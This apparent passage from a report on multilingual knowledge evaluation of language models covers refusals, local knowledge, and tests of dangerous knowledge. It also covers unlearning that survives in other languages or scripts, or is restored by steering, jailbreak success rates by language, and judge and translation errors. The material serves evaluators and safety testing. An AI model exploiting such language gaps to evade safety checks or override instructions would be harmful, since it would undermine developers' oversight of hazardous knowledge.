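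Accuracy on the answered questions can also mislead, because a model doesn't decline questions at random. It may decline the most technical ones, which it would also be more likely to get wrong. Without refusals, its English score would be between 49%, if it got all 300 declined questions wrong, and 79%, if it got them all right. The range for the second language is 54% to 64%. If the model got 60% of the declined questions right in the second language, it would score 60% there. Its English score would match that if it got 110 of the 300 declined questions right, or 37%. So recall is better in English unless the declined questions are much harder than the others.

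The totals also don't show how many facts the second language adds, or why English missed them. For that, the tester has to compare the results question by question. One breakdown that fits the totals is:

| | Right in second language | Wrong in second language | Declined in second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 380 | 90 | 20 |
| Wrong in English | 30 | 170 | 10 |
| Declined in English | 130 | 100 | 70 |

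Here the model correctly answers 160 questions in the second language that it did not answer correctly in English, which raises the any-language score to 65%. In English, it declined 130 of these questions and got the other 30 wrong. A version without refusals might well answer most of the 130 correctly in English, but it would probably still miss the 30.

The 30 right answers may not reflect knowledge. If each question had four options, blind guessing would get about 50 right out of the 200 questions that the model got wrong in English and answered in the second language. Lucky guesses would be much rarer with open questions about names and dates.

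### When English is enough

English is usually the best language for questions that have nothing to do with a particular place. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested about 80 models in English and 13 other languages. They used exam questions without local content, such as general academic ones, and questions about local culture that native speakers had selected from regional tests. They then estimated each model's ability with a simpler version of the formula that Zhang, Patel and colleagues used for refusals:

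probability of a right answer = σ(θ − b)

Here θ is the model's ability on one type of question in one language, and b is the question's difficulty, which is the same in every language. Subtracting θ in English from θ in the local language shows which language works better.

On questions without local content, the difference averaged −0.79 and never favoured the local language. At that average, a model with a 50% chance of answering such a question correctly in English would have about a 31% chance in the local language. Even in French, where the difference was −0.37, the chance would fall to 41%. For this kind of knowledge, testing only in a language other than English would make a model look worse.

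On questions about local culture, models did better on average in Chinese (+0.48) and French (+0.42) than in English, but in most other languages they did about the same or worse. Models also did better in the language of the country where their developer is based. Chinese models had an average difference of +1.07 in Chinese, compared with +0.28 for other models, so an English-only test would be especially likely to understate what a Chinese model knows about China.

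The four leading commercial models in the study, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered most local questions better in the local language. Romanou and colleagues found the same for regional questions. An English-only test of such models probably understates their local knowledge, even though they are very good at English.

Hupkes and Bogoychev found that Gemini 2.0 Flash got 34.4% of questions right in the local language and about six percentage points fewer when the same questions were in English. Of the questions it got right in at least one language, it got only 46% right in both. These averages imply that out of 100 local questions, it got roughly 20 right in both languages, 15 only in the local language and 9 only in English.

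A test only in English would therefore have missed about 15 of the 44 facts that the model stated in at least one of the two languages, and a test only in the local language would have missed 9. Some of the 15 may be scoring errors, because an answer counted only if it exactly matched the wording on a list.

In other studies, models often do as well or better in English. *Do You Know About My Nation?* tested eight models in seven languages on 49,280 questions about the geography, culture and history of nine countries. The models often answered questions about a culture more accurately in English than in its dominant language. *Macaron*, which tests reasoning about local culture in 20 languages, found little difference between English and local languages for reasoning models. Open-weight models did worse in the local languages, where they often scored close to chance on true-or-false questions.

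The choice of models may explain much of this disagreement, since a model that reads the local language poorly can do worse in it than in English, even if it learned some facts in that language. As models improve in a language, this disadvantage shrinks, and English-only tests may miss more of their local knowledge.

### Questions better answered in another language

In *Language Specific Knowledge*, Agarwal, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) tested nine open models with up to 14 billion weights in 16 languages to find the best language for each topic. (This is a different group from Aggarwal and colleagues, who tested facts about 13 countries.) *Language Specific Knowledge* used multiple-choice questions from BLEnD, which covers everyday life in different countries, CultureAtlas, which covers cultural norms, and Social IQa, which tests common sense about social situations.

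Their method has three steps:

1. Sort several thousand questions into groups by topic, such as Chinese customs.
2. Have the model reason and answer in each of the 16 languages, and record which language gives the highest accuracy for each group.
3. For a new question, find the closest group and have the model use that group's best language.

This raised accuracy by an average of 23.6% on BLEnD and 11.9% on Social IQa compared with using English for everything. These appear to be relative increases, so 23.6% would take a model from 50% accuracy to about 62%. The researchers measured the gains on questions that played no part in choosing the best of the 16 languages, so luck in that choice doesn't explain them.

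However, the models may not have had more knowledge of a topic in the language chosen for it. English was the best choice for most topics in BLEnD and Social IQa, and using a single best language for the whole dataset worked about as well as choosing one per topic. For Qwen3-8B, the best language was Portuguese in nearly 80% of the Social IQa groups, although these questions have no special connection to Portuguese. For Chinese customs, the chosen languages included Italian, Portuguese and Russian as well as Chinese.

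One of the largest improvements may reflect a problem with the English test. Gemma 3 12B scored 24% on BLEnD in English and 51% when it chose the language itself. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 24%. A model of this size should do better than that on questions about everyday life in Britain or the United States, two of the countries covered. The English prompt or the required answer format may have caused the low score.

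CultureAtlas provides better evidence that the right language depends on the topic. The chosen languages varied much more there, and the method beat the best alternative by 10.4%. One alternative was to use each country's most widely spoken language, but this defaulted to English for many countries because the local language was not among the 16. All of these models are small, so the results are weak evidence of how much an English-only test would miss in a leading model.

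### Tests of dangerous knowledge

Developers test for dangerous knowledge mostly in English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief, describes tests of knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks as especially concentrated in English. The brief doesn't break this down by developer, and some may run tests in other languages without publishing them. Anthropic's published results in seven languages measure how Claude responds to harmful requests, not what it knows about weapons.

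The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the developer's test of the model on all 408 chemistry questions in WMDP. The test was presumably only in English, since the public version of WMDP is in English. The report presents the score as a measure of knowledge relevant to chemical threats, not of whether the model could or would help somebody develop a weapon.

The scoring method largely rules out refusals. The testing software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the four options and counts the most probable one as its answer, so the model never writes a reply in which it could decline. Safety training could still shift the probabilities, but testers won't have missing answers like the 300 in the invented example. If the model recalls a fact better in another language, this method still won't detect the difference.

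Running WMDP in other languages would show how often that happens. Published results from translated versions are hard to find, if any exist, so there are no reliable aggregate figures for how much extra dangerous knowledge a model shows in Chinese, Russian or any other language.

Evidence from ordinary academic questions suggests the effect on WMDP would be small. Much of WMDP covers scientific background, because its creators chose questions about topics close to hazardous knowledge but not sensitive themselves. Models presumably learn most of this from English text, and Zhang and colleagues found English ahead of all 13 other languages on questions without local content. Information that appears mainly in another country's technical literature could behave more like the facts in ECLeKTic. A translated WMDP would provide little evidence about such information, since the questions would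 still come from an English test.

A small effect would also be hard to detect. If a model gets 60% of 408 questions right, the margin of error is about five points either way. That is more than the three points that other languages added for English questions on widely known facts. Comparing the answers to each question in both languages would be more precise than comparing two overall scores, but the testers would need to publish or at least analyse the individual answers.

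### Facts that survive unlearning in English

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain text. Developers can use it to remove private or dangerous information. If they train and test in the same language, they may overestimate how much they have removed.

Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, planted false details about 100 news stories in Llama 3 8B. They trained nine versions of the model, each with the false details in a different language, and then asked about them in all nine languages. To remove the false details, they trained the models to minimise

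average error on true articles − average error on false articles

This makes the true articles more probable and the false ones less so.

When a model had learned the false details in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers, whatever the language of the question. When it had learned them in another language, unlearning in English removed 90% of the false answers to English questions but only 55% of those to questions in that other language. Further training didn't raise the 55%. Someone who tested only in English would have thought the unlearning had worked.

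Unlearning in the original language removed 97% of the false answers in that language but increased those in English by 11%. Lu and Koehn removed nearly all false answers in every language by unlearning with a mixture of English and the original language. This works only if the developer knows which language the model learned the information in.

#### A test in 174 languages and scripts

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues ran a much larger test in September 2026, described in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*. They taught models from three families a set of facts, many of them about invented authors, in one of 27 languages. They then removed the facts in the same language and measured what remained in 173 other combinations of language and script.

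Their measure compares the probability that the model gives to the right answer at three points:

share left = (after unlearning − never learned) ÷ (after learning − never learned)

For example, suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.80 after learning, 0.24 after unlearning, and 0.10 in a similar model that never learned the facts. The share left is (0.24 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or 20%, so the share removed is 80%.

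The researchers stopped each run once it had removed about 95% in the language used for unlearning, to compare the methods fairly. The table shows how much each method removed in that language and in the others.

| Method | Removed in the same language | Removed in other languages, average | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
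| SimNPO | 97.2% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

(Figures above 100% mean that the right answer became less probable than in a model that had never learned it.)

RMU, which the creators of WMDP proposed for removing dangerous knowledge, did worst in languages other than the one used for unlearning. The languages in which facts survived best were mostly low-resource, but Russian and Chinese were also difficult.

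These percentages make the problem look larger than it was in absolute terms. Learning the facts raised the probability of a right answer by 0.82 on average in the original language but by only 0.09 when both the question and answer were in another language, so a large share of that smaller gain could remain and still be little knowledge. When only the question was in another language, the average gain was 0.47, and all three methods removed more than 90% of it.

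Even within one language, a model could still produce a removed fact when the question was written in a different alphabet. After the researchers used Hindi questions in Latin letters to remove facts, the probability of one answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters. When the same question was in the normal Hindi script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

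#### How reliable is a check in English?

Unlearning seems to carry over better from English to other languages than from other languages to English. In one set of results from *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), which used GradDiff to unlearn facts about invented authors, models assigned the right answers in French a probability of 0.96 before unlearning. Unlearning in English reduced this to 0.24, not far above the 0.10 of a model that had never learned the facts. Unlearning in Hindi reduced the probability of the right answers in English only from 0.98 to 0.78.

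English may also be the best single language for checking the result of unlearning. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) scores how much of the information that a model no longer states in one language persists in others. When English was the language checked, the score was 0.05 for languages left out of the unlearning and 0.07 to 0.17 for the other languages used in it. When Tamil was checked, the corresponding scores were 0.13 to 0.19 and up to 0.44. So a fact that a model no longer states in English is probably gone from most other languages too, but some facts will remain.

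*Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning in English removed little of the targeted information, even in English. On a scale where 1 is complete retention, models scored 0.87 to 0.92 in English and 0.98 to 1.00 in Chinese, German, Korean and Russian. Because the method hardly worked in English, we can infer little from these scores about how successful unlearning carries over to other languages.

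Studies conflict on whether unlearning in more languages works better. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that using several languages together removed more and gave more even results in the languages not used. When Lu and Koehn used 20 languages, excluding English and the original language, false answers more than doubled in low-resource languages outside the 20. Skow and colleagues found that using every language did more damage to the facts and abilities they wanted to keep.

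A model may also retain unlearned facts that it no longer states in any language. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that unlearning mainly changes a model's later layers. The researchers calculated the direction of this change in the model's internal state and steered the model along it, which restored knowledge in several languages without retraining on the removed text. The unlearning had evidently suppressed the facts without fully erasing them.

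Most of these experiments removed facts that researchers had recently added to fairly small open models. Dangerous knowledge from pre-training comes from many more documents and possibly from several languages, so it could be harder to remove. None of these results shows how much dangerous knowledge survives in other languages after a developer removes it in English.

### Mistaking weak language skills for ignorance

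Testing in other languages can lead to the opposite mistake of underestimating what a model knows. Hupkes and Bogoychev tested models on sets of questions in 31 languages. The Bengali set, about Bengali topics, was among the hardest when they asked it in Bengali but the fourth easiest when they asked the same questions in English. Hindi questions also became much easier in English. The models evidently knew many of the answers but had trouble with the language.

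Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for such problems by subtracting the gap on questions without local content from the gap on local questions. In Telugu and Nepali, models scored 1.22 lower than in English on questions without local content, but only 0.27 lower on local questions. The difference of 0.95 suggests that models can access local knowledge better in these languages than their raw scores show. The corrected figure favoured the local language in 98% of model-language combinations.

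That correction assumes that weak language skills lower scores equally on both kinds of question. The correction could also exaggerate the advantage of local languages, because the questions without local content are translations of well-known English exam questions, and models may have seen the originals in training. This would raise their English scores on those questions and make their general weakness in Telugu look worse than it is.

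Results from models with extra training in one language provide some independent support. Two models adapted to Persian and Arabic did better than general models on local questions in those languages, but their corrected figures were slightly lower. They seem to have improved mainly by handling the language better. Two Greek models and a Polish one improved on both measures, so they may have learned new facts as well.

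Poor translation can lower a score too. When Hupkes and Bogoychev replaced human translations of English questions with machine translations, every model's average score fell by 2% to 34% of its original value. Machine translation may have made some questions impossible to answer.

Even in English, a low score doesn't always mean that a model lacks knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8% on the English questions in Hupkes and Bogoychev's study, compared with an average of 26.9% across all 31 languages. The researchers found that the scoring software could not read the model's English answers, and they left the model out of their comparison of knowledge between languages.

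## How can a knowledge test cover more than one language?

A tester who finds different scores in two languages needs to know that the difference comes from the model. Bad translations, or a judge that marks one language less accurately than the other, can each create a difference as large as the gap the tester is looking for. Scores also vary by chance, and detecting a five-point gap reliably can take 650 to 1,000 questions per language, so a small budget covers only one or two well-chosen languages besides English.

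### A joint test in ten languages

AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union ran into these problems when they tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) described the tests in February 2025, and *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported the full results in January 2026.

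The exercise tested safeguards rather than knowledge, but a knowledge test needs the same translation and marking. The full set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, and the participants produced over 6,000 new translations. A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable (safe and relevant) and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators then judged the replies in their own languages, and their judgments counted in the final figures.

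On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, within roughly 10 to 15% of it. The gap was much larger in some categories. For example, 63.7% of attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English.

On privacy, by contrast, both models scored lower in English than in their best other language, one by about 8% and the other by 14%. In English, they often warned the user about privacy and then helped anyway.

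Small differences in these results mean little, because the figures come from one run per language and some languages had only one annotator. The four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and one sometimes changed their verdict on a second reading. The Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them agree with it more often.

### When the judge makes more mistakes in one language

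The judge and the annotators disagreed in 18.9% of Japanese cases, 15.0% of Telugu, 10.6% of Mandarin, 8.9% of Persian, 8.3% of French and 6.7% of Korean. They disagreed in at most 5% of cases in each of the other four languages, including English.

According to Vij and colleagues, the most common cause of disagreement between the judge and the annotator was a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful content. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about DNA testing it. The model explained what the test would require and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the reply because it was factual and included a warning, while the annotator rejected it for encouraging the test.

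The percentages seem to combine disagreements about harm with disagreements about what counts as a refusal. In French, for example, the judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability 97% of the time but disagreed about refusals in 8% of cases on two of the three datasets. The Japanese team published separate counts for 400 replies from each model:

| | Model 1, judge | Model 1, people | Model 2, judge | Model 2, people |
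|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, refused | 67 | 152 | 150 | 224 |
| Acceptable, did not refuse | 292 | 167 | 239 | 146 |
| Unacceptable | 41 | 81 | 11 | 30 |

Whenever the judge was wrong about acceptability, it accepted a reply that the annotators had rejected. It accepted 90% of Model 1's replies, while the annotators accepted 80%. It also missed more than half of that model's refusals.

Such a judge can hide a real gap between languages or report a false one. Suppose that people accept 90% of Model 1's replies in English and that the judge makes no mistakes in English. The true gap in acceptable replies between English and Japanese is then ten points, but the judge reports none. If the model refuses 38% of requests in both languages, the judge reports 38% in English but only 17% in Japanese, a false gap of 21 points.

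Judges can also be too strict. One judge accepted a model's English story about a man called Caleb who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected the Persian version, whose hero had an Afghan name, for endorsing illegal weapons.

#### Correcting a knowledge score

The same thing can happen with factual answers. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions in both English and Telugu. The judge marks English perfectly, but in Telugu it rejects 10% of right answers, perhaps because it doesn't recognise the spelling of a name, and accepts 2% of wrong ones. The Telugu score is then

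60% × 0.90 + 40% × 0.02 = 54.8%

This looks like a five-point knowledge gap. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the calculation:

true accuracy = (score − share of wrong answers accepted) ÷ (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

Here the corrected score is (0.548 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 60%. The tester has to estimate the two shares from answers that people have marked. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers marked by hand, the corrected Telugu score would still have a margin of error of about four points, even with unlimited test questions. Marking 800 answers instead of 200 would halve that margin.

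The tester also shouldn't reuse the judge's English error rates for Telugu. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied a similar shortcut, in which a tester measures a judge's error rates on one model and uses them to correct another model's scores. In one subject, this made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler compared models rather than languages, but the correction fails whenever the judge's error rates differ between the two models or languages.

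The same judge can also reach different verdicts in different languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) describes an earlier study of five judges in 25 languages. The consistency of a judge's verdicts across languages averaged about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was lower in low-resource languages. Yet most researchers rely on a single judge. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys 33 papers and lists only one that combined the verdicts of several judges.

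### When translation changes the question

In the joint exercise, one English prompt asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds much more innocent. Another prompt asked for the English word "Hello" in Spanish, but the translator had changed "Hello" to the Malay "Helo", and the model refused because "Helo" isn't an English word. In both cases, the translation changed the question the model was answering.

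*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much translation errors affect scores on machine-translated exam questions. In one Slovenian mathematics problem, the translation changed feet to metres, which made the expected answer wrong. A translation error lowered the chance of a right answer by about 6 to 8 percentage points, after accounting for whether the model could solve the English original. GPT-5.2 found errors in 63% of the translated cases, which implies an overall loss of about 4.3 points. That could account for most of a five-point gap between languages. However, GPT-5.2 and professional translators often marked different errors, so the 63% is uncertain. The errors hardly changed the ranking of models, so a translated test may still be good enough to compare models within one language.

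Machine translation can also make a test too easy. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models the same questions in human translations and in translations by a language model. The models did better on the machine version in all 23 comparisons, though only 12 of the differences were statistically significant. On a reading test in Tamil, the gap from English was 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 with the machine translation. Du and colleagues suggest that machine translations stay closer to the English wording, which is easier for these models. Mistakes in the human translations could also explain part of the difference.

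The direction of the bias is therefore hard to predict, so the tester needs a native speaker to check a sample of the translations. For *PISA-Bench* (2025), native speakers reviewed 50 translated questions per language and found 76% error-free in Spanish and 88% in French. If errors lower scores on the affected questions by 6 to 8 points, as Thellmann and colleagues found, the 24% error rate in Spanish would lower the overall score by about 1.5 to 2 points.

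A knowledge test in several languages also needs a rule for writing proper names. Translators in the joint exercise were instructed to leave them unchanged, but some teams respelled them in the local script. In one Telugu prompt with respelled names, a model read "Bunkyo High School" as "Bank High School". The choice can change a knowledge test's results considerably, because models have trouble with names written in another script. Leaving names in Latin letters tests whether the model can recall a fact once it recognises the name. Respelling them also tests whether it recognises the name, as a Telugu speaker's question might.

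The tester should also record the language of each reply. One model in the joint exercise answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. An English reply can show that the model knows a fact, but it may be useless to the person who asked.

### What the industry recommends for dangerous knowledge

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, argues in its July 2026 brief that English-only tests may understate what a model can do, because some technical knowledge appears mainly in other languages. The brief covers tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks. The argument is plausible, but the brief includes no measurement of the effect.

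The Forum suggests dividing languages into three tiers. The first would get full capability tests. Developers would choose its languages by number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers, the variety of language families and scripts, and the resources available. The second would get basic tests. The third, made up of low-resource languages, would get a minimum level of safety testing and some targeted research. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages, since an attacker can use any language, however few people speak it.

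The brief recommends that native speakers write questions from scratch, because translated English tests can miss dangers that have no English equivalent. But a tester can't compare Chinese and English scores if the two sets of questions are unrelated. Translating the locally written questions into English, as in MultiLoKo, solves this by giving the tester the same questions in both languages.

Many multilingual tests are translations of older English ones, so if a model's training data includes the English questions, the translated ones may be compromised too. Such a leak could also widen the measured gap, because the model may have memorised the English wording but not the translation. The Forum recommends keeping questions private and replacing them regularly.

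Questions about weapons are harder to translate because they can contain information that would help an attacker, and each translator, translation service or marking platform that handles them adds a risk of leaks. Export controls may also restrict which foreign experts can see them. The people who write and mark the questions need to be fluent in the language and expert in the field, and few people are both.

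The Forum also considers static questions insufficient for assessing these risks. It wants testers to measure how much more a user can achieve with a model than without it, including by searching the web in the same language. A knowledge test can't measure that, but it can show whether a model gives correct facts in other languages that it doesn't give in English.

### A design for a small budget

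Suppose a tester wants to know what a model knows about coffee diseases and can afford one extra language.

1. **Choose the language by where the knowledge is written.** The tester looks up the main sources for a sample of topics. If many are in Portuguese, Portuguese is a better choice than Hindi, although Hindi has more speakers.
2. **Draw a random subset of questions.** A Portuguese-speaking expert writes a large set from Portuguese sources, and the tester picks from it at random, so that the result applies to the whole set. Questions from English sources need a separate score. If Portuguese does better on one half and English on the other, a combined score could show no difference.
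3. **Translate the questions into English and check the result.** A second bilingual speaker reviews at least 50 translations. If many contain errors, the speaker reviews the rest.
4. **Ask each question four times in Portuguese and eight times in English, with varied wording.** Four attempts in each language give a fair comparison of accuracy. To see whether Portuguese brings out additional facts, the tester compares how often at least one of the eight English attempts is right with how often at least one of four English and four Portuguese attempts is. The totals must match because extra attempts alone raise an any-language score.
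5. **Score refusals separately.** Each reply counts as right, wrong, declined or unclear, so that the tester doesn't mistake refusals for poor recall.
6. **Check the judge in both languages.** A fluent speaker marks about 200 answers per language without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge has made more than a few mistakes, the speaker marks the rest. This is less work than it sounds for short factual answers, since many will be identical.

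Software can mark questions whose answer is a year or a number, so including plenty of these reduces the work further.

### How many questions?

The number of questions depends on how often the model gets a question right in one language and wrong in the other. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the formula is

questions needed = 7.85 × (d − g²) ÷ g²

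Here g is the gap and d is the share of questions whose results differ between the two languages. The 7.85 comes from the chosen 80% and 5%.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses an equivalent formula to compare two models, and it works equally well for one model in two languages. In Kotawala's example, the scores are 65% and 60%. Out of 1,000 questions, this could mean 190 that are right only in English and 140 that are right only in Portuguese, so d is 0.33:

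7.85 × (0.33 − 0.0025) ÷ 0.0025 = 1,028 questions

The table shows approximate numbers for other cases, with one attempt per language.

| Gap to detect | 10% of questions differ | 20% differ | 33% differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 | 2,870 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 1,030 |
| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 250 |

Using the same questions in both languages saves a lot of work. In Kotawala's example, a tester using different questions would need about 1,470 per language. Kotawala also warns of a common mistake with standard sample-size calculators, which are designed for unrelated groups. A tester who adjusts the output of some of these calculators in the obvious way to account for paired questions gets 515 questions, half the correct number.

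Repeated attempts reduce the number further. Some questions differ between languages only because the model was lucky in one of them, and averaging several attempts removes much of this luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for this. If luck accounts for half of the variation in Kotawala's example, four attempts per language reduce that half to a quarter of its size:

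1,028 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4) = about 640 questions

Even unlimited attempts couldn't bring the number of questions needed below 514, because the other half of the variation comes from the choice of questions. A pilot with 100 questions would give a rough estimate of that share. Extra attempts are usually worthwhile, since a model's answers cost much less than writing and translating another question.

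At the same rate of disagreement, the smallest gap that the 408 chemistry questions in WMDP would reliably reveal is about eight points with one attempt per language, or six with four attempts.

Spreading a fixed number of questions over many languages leaves too few in each language to detect small gaps. *PolyRoute* (2026), a test of how well systems route users' requests, has 322 questions in twelve languages, or about 26 per language. If two systems disagree on a quarter of the questions, the gap between them in one language must reach 34 points for the test to detect it reliably under a stricter standard for false alarms.

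Asking the same 640 questions in five languages gives less precision than asking 3,200 different questions, because a question that is hard in one language is often hard in the others. In a mathematics test with 250 problems in ten languages, Miller found that the true margin of error was almost twice the one calculated by treating them as 2,500 separate questions.

### When to stop adding languages

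Each extra language requires another 640 translations, another check of the judge and another fluent expert. It also adds another chance of a false alarm. With three languages besides English, the test needs 860 questions instead of 640 to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

For widely documented facts, adding even one language to an English test may not be worthwhile. Other languages added only about three points to what repeated attempts in English revealed. Detecting a difference that small could take nearly 2,900 questions, and translation errors alone could produce it. The tester would learn more from additional English attempts or better English questions.

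For local or specialised knowledge, the tester can start with the language that has the most relevant sources. If four attempts in that language add no more right answers than four extra attempts in English, a language with fewer sources is unlikely to add more. If the expected gain is smaller than the likely error from translation and marking, asking more questions won't help, because a larger sample reduces only chance error.

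When models perform similarly in several languages, a test can sometimes use one of them to represent the others. Du and colleagues found average losses of 1.7 to 1.8 points in German, French and Spanish, so a tester interested in general ability may need only one of the three. This doesn't apply to knowledge written mainly in one of those languages.

A gap measured in one model doesn't always carry over to another. In Tamil, all eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points, while the other 17 models lost between 2.9 and 5.7. A short pilot could detect a loss of 15 points, but 100 questions would be too few to detect a loss of five.

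A developer could reasonably leave Zulu out of a knowledge test but include it in a test of refusals. A model usually recalls fewer facts in a language with little text online, so adding Zulu to a test of general knowledge will seldom reveal much. But Zulu was one of the languages in which GPT-4 most often answered harmful requests in 2023.
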